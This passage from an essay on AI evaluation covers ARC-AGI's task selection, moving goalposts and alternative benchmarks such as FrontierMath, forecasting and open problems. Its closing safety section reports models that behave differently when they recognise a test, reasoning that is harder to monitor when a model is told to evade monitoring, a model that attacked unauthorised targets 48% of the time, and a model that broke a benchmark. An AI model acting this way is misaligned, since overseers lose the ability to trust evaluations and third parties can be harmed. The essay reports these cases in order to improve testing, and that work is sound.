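Chollet and colleagues say that an important characteristic of ARC tasks is that they are hard for AI and easy for people. ARC Prize deliberately selects tasks for this. In December 2024, before releasing the second version of ARC, it promised that the new version would be "verified easy for humans, harder for AI". The designers then removed puzzles that a program had solved in 2020 and puzzles that fewer than two people had solved.

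This kind of selection can create a gap in scores where there is no difference in ability. Suppose a person and a machine can each solve 60% of 1,000 tasks, and that success by one is unrelated to success by the other. The person will solve about 240 tasks that the machine fails (0.6 × 0.4 × 1,000). On a test made of those tasks, the person scores 100% and the machine scores 0%. Selecting the tasks that only the machine solves would produce a test of about the same length with the scores reversed.

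A second machine of the same ability, but with unrelated failures, would then score 60% on the first test, which would look like a breakthrough even though AI had not improved.

ARC's selection was much milder than this. The programs used to filter the second version were from 2020, not the leading models of 2025, and all four models that ARC Prize listed at the launch of the third version scored about 0.5% or less. If they had failed by bad luck, at least one would probably have done better, so the machines of the time had a real weakness in common. But the size of the gap at launch still depends on which tasks the designers looked for, so it doesn't measure the gap between machines and people in general.

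### Is each new version a moved goalpost?

The third criticism is that ARC Prize replaces each version of its test once machines can pass it. This resembles the AI effect, in which people stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence after a computer does it. o3 passed the 80% mark that Chollet had named to Patel, though it had some training on ARC puzzles. Chollet denied that o3 was AGI, and by then ARC Prize was preparing ARC-AGI-2.

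ARC-AGI-3 had a similar history. Semafor reported the foundation's claim that the test would warn when true AGI arrived. After Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize called the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but not AGI, and noted that it had said at launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. This response is consistent with Chollet's statement that a rapid rise would mean progress. It is harder to reconcile with the promised warning, because a warning is of little use if the foundation has to decide afterwards whether it was real.

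ARC Prize replies that the series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as AI improves. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, one type of task that people learn easily and a machine doesn't is enough to show that the machine is not AGI, even if somebody went looking for that task.

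This is a good answer to the criticism about selection, but only when ARC Prize claims that a gap exists. A counterexample doesn't show how large the gap is or whether it matters for any particular job. It would help to know how hard each counterexample was to find. Suppose designers had to try two or three types of task in 2019 to find one that the leading models failed, and 50 in 2027. That would be good evidence that the gap had narrowed, even if the models scored close to zero on the new test both times. ARC Prize could record these searches and publish them with the scores.

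Aguilera Briones also asks who has the authority to set, certify and revise a threshold for AGI, because whoever sets it also decides when people can say that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize writes its own tests, certifies the scores and decides when to move on. As a non-profit with no model to sell, it is better placed to do so than an AI company. It would be better still if it said before each launch what it would conclude from a perfect score, as it partly did for ARC-AGI-3.

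### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The new test is supposed to address an "invention gap", with tasks that require inventing new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September ARC Prize had said it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

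Faisal reports that ARC Prize believes leading systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. If so, the remaining difference from people might be in coming up with ideas and questions. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which relied on existing methods, fits this view.

A test of invention will be harder to design than a game, because the designer may not know in advance what success looks like. A program can check a grid or whether a player has finished a level because the designer has already defined the goal. Somebody also has to decide whether an invention is new or a rearrangement of old ideas, and most human inventions combine things that already existed. If ARC Prize settles that distinction only after it sees what the models produce, the complaint about moving goalposts will be much stronger.

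The comparison with people will change too. So far, ARC Prize has recruited members of the public and shown that at least two of them could do each task in a short session. But few people can come up with a new and valuable idea on demand in 90 minutes. If ARC-AGI-4 required the inventiveness of an exceptional scientist, it would no longer measure a gap between machines and ordinary people. ARC Prize would need small problems on which most people regularly come up with something new.

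### What would count against the approach

Researchers could fairly test whether ARC meets Chollet's requirement of predictive validity by giving several models the same unfamiliar job, such as working with a company's private software, and measuring how much practice and feedback each needed to do it reliably. Choosing models released within a few months of each other would largely remove the effect of general progress. If adding ARC scores did not improve a forecast of the results based on the models' other benchmark scores, ARC would have failed by Chollet's own standard. Researchers could not use Epoch AI's overall capability index as it stands for that forecast, because it includes the first two versions of ARC.

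Researchers could try this with the scores for late 2026. With the Standard harness, Faisal gives 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 and 49.8% for Gemini 4 Argon on ARC-AGI-3. With the companies' own memory features, the leading models all score above 97%. If the models with higher Standard scores also learnt new work faster, that would support the plainer test. If all three learnt equally quickly, the 31-point spread would probably reflect how well each model works with limited memory. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but researchers could add others with scores in between.

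The remaining gap between people and AI systems on these puzzles could also turn out to be real but unimportant. Suppose AI systems learned new jobs as quickly as people in one workplace after another, but ARC Prize could still find puzzles they couldn't solve. They would fall short of AGI under ARC Prize's definition, but employers and governments would no longer learn anything they needed to know from the low scores. It would be just as damaging for ARC if systems scored nearly perfectly on each new version but needed retraining whenever their work changed, because ARC would have failed to measure the ability Chollet designed it to detect.

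## Other ways to evaluate AI systems on tasks they were not prepared for

Besides using ARC, evaluators can test systems on new tasks by writing secret questions, using very recent ones, generating variants of old ones, inventing games, or asking questions that nobody can answer yet. It helps to compare these designs by whom the task is new to. Chollet's criterion requires it to be new to the system's developers as well as to the system.

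| Design | Who has not seen the task or its answer | How developers can still game the test |
|---|---|---|
| Secret questions | The system and its developers, if the secret holds | Get access to the questions, or practise on similar ones |
| Recent questions | Any system whose training ended before they appeared | Train on earlier editions |
| Generated variants | The system, as far as each exact item goes | Copy the generator and train on its output |
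| Unseen games | The system and its developers | Practise on lookalikes, or exploit faults in the game |
| Forecasts | Nobody knows the answer | Copy a market price |
| Open research problems | Nobody has published a solution | Make many attempts and announce only the successes |

### Secret questions

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each spent several weeks on a small research project, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025. Epoch AI thought that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026 GPT-6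 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run Python code, using up to a million tokens per problem, and must submit a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and normally tests models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers.

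OpenAI has access to many of the FrontierMath problems because it funded the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has the problems and solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the first version of Tier 4. Those 28 were not new to the company in Chollet's sense, whether or not it trained a model on them.

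Epoch AI can check for an unfair advantage by comparing results on the problems OpenAI could see with results on those it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 it couldn't (55%). If access had helped, we would expect the opposite. Access can't explain Astra's result either, because Astra missed only one problem and so must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had never seen.

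A model can also find a correct answer without the mathematics the question is supposed to require. At launch, models had solved only three Tier 4 problems, and they had relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own.

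Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because few people can check the questions. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Before the update, some models may have lost points for correct answers.

### Recent questions, generated variants and games

Some evaluators regularly replace their questions and test each model on those that first appeared after its training data ended. A model whose training data ended in June, for example, can't have been trained on a question that first appeared in August.

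OpenAI did something similar with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Models may have read about the older vulnerabilities during training, so OpenAI built a second test from vulnerabilities of June to August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these results:

| Model | Original test | June–August 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
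| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Earlier exposure may explain part of the drop, but the recent vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit. The comparison between the models is more informative. Astra's score was less than a third higher than Sol's on the original test but seven times as high on the recent one. Astra also found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, so it did more than repeat published attacks.

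However, OpenAI chose the vulnerabilities, ran the test and reported the scores, so the test was not new to the developers. An independent group could solve that problem by choosing the questions itself, but it would still be hard to stop companies from practising on earlier editions, since new editions usually keep the same format.

Generated variants take less work to produce. A program changes the details of a known item, such as the numbers in a school arithmetic problem or the layout of a game level. Variants can show whether a success was a fluke, as the fresh exercises in *PotARCin* did for GPT-5.4.

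To make the generator harder for developers to reconstruct, Chollet suggested replacing it with a "teacher" program that keeps learning. The teacher would create tasks that were new and difficult for a particular system but still solvable by it. It would also draw on an outside source, such as the real world, to keep the tasks from becoming repetitive. But two systems would get different tasks, making their scores hard to compare, and a company could build its own teacher to train its models.

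Hidden games, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, can be new to both the system and its developers, but scores still depend on the software around the model. A capable system may find a fault in the game. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions that Astra discovered "a creative way to break" Epoch AI's board-game benchmark. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether a system won and how it won.

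### Questions about the future

In forecasting tournaments, entrants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Nobody can leak the answers beforehand, because even the question writers don't know them.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, but two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

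Forecasting tournaments protect very well against memorised answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. But the type of task may still be familiar. Developers know the format and the usual subjects, and can practise on past questions with known answers. In Chollet's terms, most forecasting questions are known unknowns, so tournament results are only modest evidence of how a system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

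Forecasters can also do well by copying. ForecastBench is another test of this kind, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. It cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024. On some questions, forecasters can see a prediction market's price, which already combines many people's opinions. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price without forecasting anything would have outscored most of them.

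Rankings can also mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a bot that came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which put it in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among them, below the middle.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Open research problems have no published solution for a model to memorise. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems, selecting only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, up to 72 hours and no internet access.

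GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then tried Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved five conjectures at least once. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. An announcement of only the five proofs would have been accurate but would have left out the 63 failures and the average cost of over $44,000 per success. In the controlled run, the average was about $10,000 per success.

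Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that, with announcements of this kind, "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also objects that companies often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human guidance, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that usually nobody tries several models on the same problems.

Even their own careful test shows how easily a budget can go wrong. They used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for Astra because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high. Astra's failed attempts had actually cost $545–572 each. To correct for this, they later excluded a proof that had cost $405.

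By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), attributes many of the solutions to an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Later models may learn these proofs in training, so Epoch AI suggests leaving out any problem solved before a model's training data ends. This works for published proofs, but a company could train a model on its own proofs before releasing them.

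Another weakness is that evaluators don't know how hard an open problem is, or sometimes whether it has a solution. In Epoch AI's *Open Problems*, a program checks whether a proposed object, such as a particular curve, has the required properties. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of those problems can't be solved in the required form, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Epoch AI also sells access to the checking programs, so a buyer can try many candidate answers in private and submit the one that passes. OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

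The First Proof project avoids the uncertainty by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In its second round, four AI systems produced 39 solutions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that received a passing grade. Grading took a great deal of human work because two or three expert referees had to read each solution.

Proving a new theorem may also require only old methods. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to a known technique may be enough to solve even a famous problem. Solving one is valuable either way, but it doesn't by itself show that a system can cope with an unfamiliar type of task.

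### What evaluators should report

If Chollet is right, a score means little unless developers explain how the system got it. They should state when the training data ended and whether they trained the model on similar tasks, including artificial ones. They should also describe the software around the model and say whether anyone designed it for the test. In *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, Metaculus asked 39 developers how they had built their bots, and concluded that the software around the model makes "a much larger difference" when everyone uses a leading model.

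The number of attempts matters for the same reason as with the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in one run and eight (17%) across two runs combined. Only the first figure should be compared with another model's single run. Evaluators should also report the cost of every attempt, including failures.

The learning curve, which shows how performance changes with practice, is the hardest thing to report. Suppose two systems with similar preparation start an unfamiliar job. Each handles 100 cases and gets feedback after every one. The table shows their success rates at different stages.

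| Cases completed | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 60% |
| 40 | 30% | 75% |
| 60 | 45% | 80% |
| 80 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% |

Systems A and B would score the same on a benchmark that tested them at the end. But B reached 80% after 60 cases while A needed all 100, so B is the better learner by Chollet's standard.

If the success rates change steadily between the stages in the table, A makes about 60 mistakes and B about 32. If the job then changes so much that both have to start over, an employer should expect A to make many more mistakes than B again, though one curve is limited evidence for that.

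A third system might score 80% from the first case to the last. It would make only about 20 mistakes, so an employer might reasonably prefer it for this job. But its flat curve would not show how well it learns. To measure that, evaluators would have to give it a job it couldn't already do.

### Safety tests and unforeseen conditions

Safety evaluators usually start with a list of hazards, such as a model helping with a cyberattack or deleting a user's files. Suppose a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios of this sort. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. We could therefore be fairly confident that its failure rate was below 0.3% on scenarios from the same source, but the result sets no limit on how often it would fail in situations that nobody had listed.

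*A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a warning from the 2026 International AI Safety Report that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how systems will perform in the real world. More than 100 experts prepared the report, with the support of over 30 countries and international organisations. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently when they do.

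That second problem goes beyond Chollet's critique, because a safety test must be both new and hard to recognise as a test. A new scenario can still look artificial. Evaluators could check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring.

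After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a serious problem, but by then OpenAI knew about the problem and could train against it, so the score doesn't show how Astra would behave in a new kind of incident.

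A better test of unforeseen conditions would follow Chollet's proposal for games. An independent group would write scenarios with unfamiliar tools, rules and failures, and keep them from the developers. If the developers later saw some scenarios to fix a problem, the group would need others the developers hadn't seen to check whether the fix worked more widely. The group should also test the system again after long use. For example, Astra can keep notes during long jobs in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so it may behave differently after weeks of work than it did on the first day.

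The learning curve also matters for safety. An AI system that learns by making mistakes may be acceptable in a game but not in a hospital, even if it eventually performs well. Where mistakes are dangerous, evaluators would need the risk term that Chollet left out of his formula.

Regulators and buyers could reply that they often need a much simpler test. A hospital that buys software to read one type of scan wants to know the error rate on its own machines and patients, and has little reason to care how quickly the software could learn another job. A regulator also has to treat companies consistently. If it publishes a test, companies know what the law requires, and others can check its decision. A company that failed a secret test of an unforeseen hazard might fairly ask how it could have complied.

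This is a strong argument for task-specific tests, and Chollet accepts them for narrow jobs. The 48% failure rate is a reason to test any system for known hazards too. But a regulator should approve the scan reader only for the scans and conditions in the test. It can't limit approval this way for a general assistant that works with a company's files, email and software, because nobody can list everything the assistant will encounter. For that assistant, the regulator would also need reports of incidents after release and the power to restrict its use.

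A buyer can sometimes get both kinds of evidence from one test. The hospital could try the software on its own recent scans, which the developers have never seen, and include some from a new machine or an unusual group of patients. It would learn the software's error rate on the job it needs done, and something about how the software performs when that job changes.
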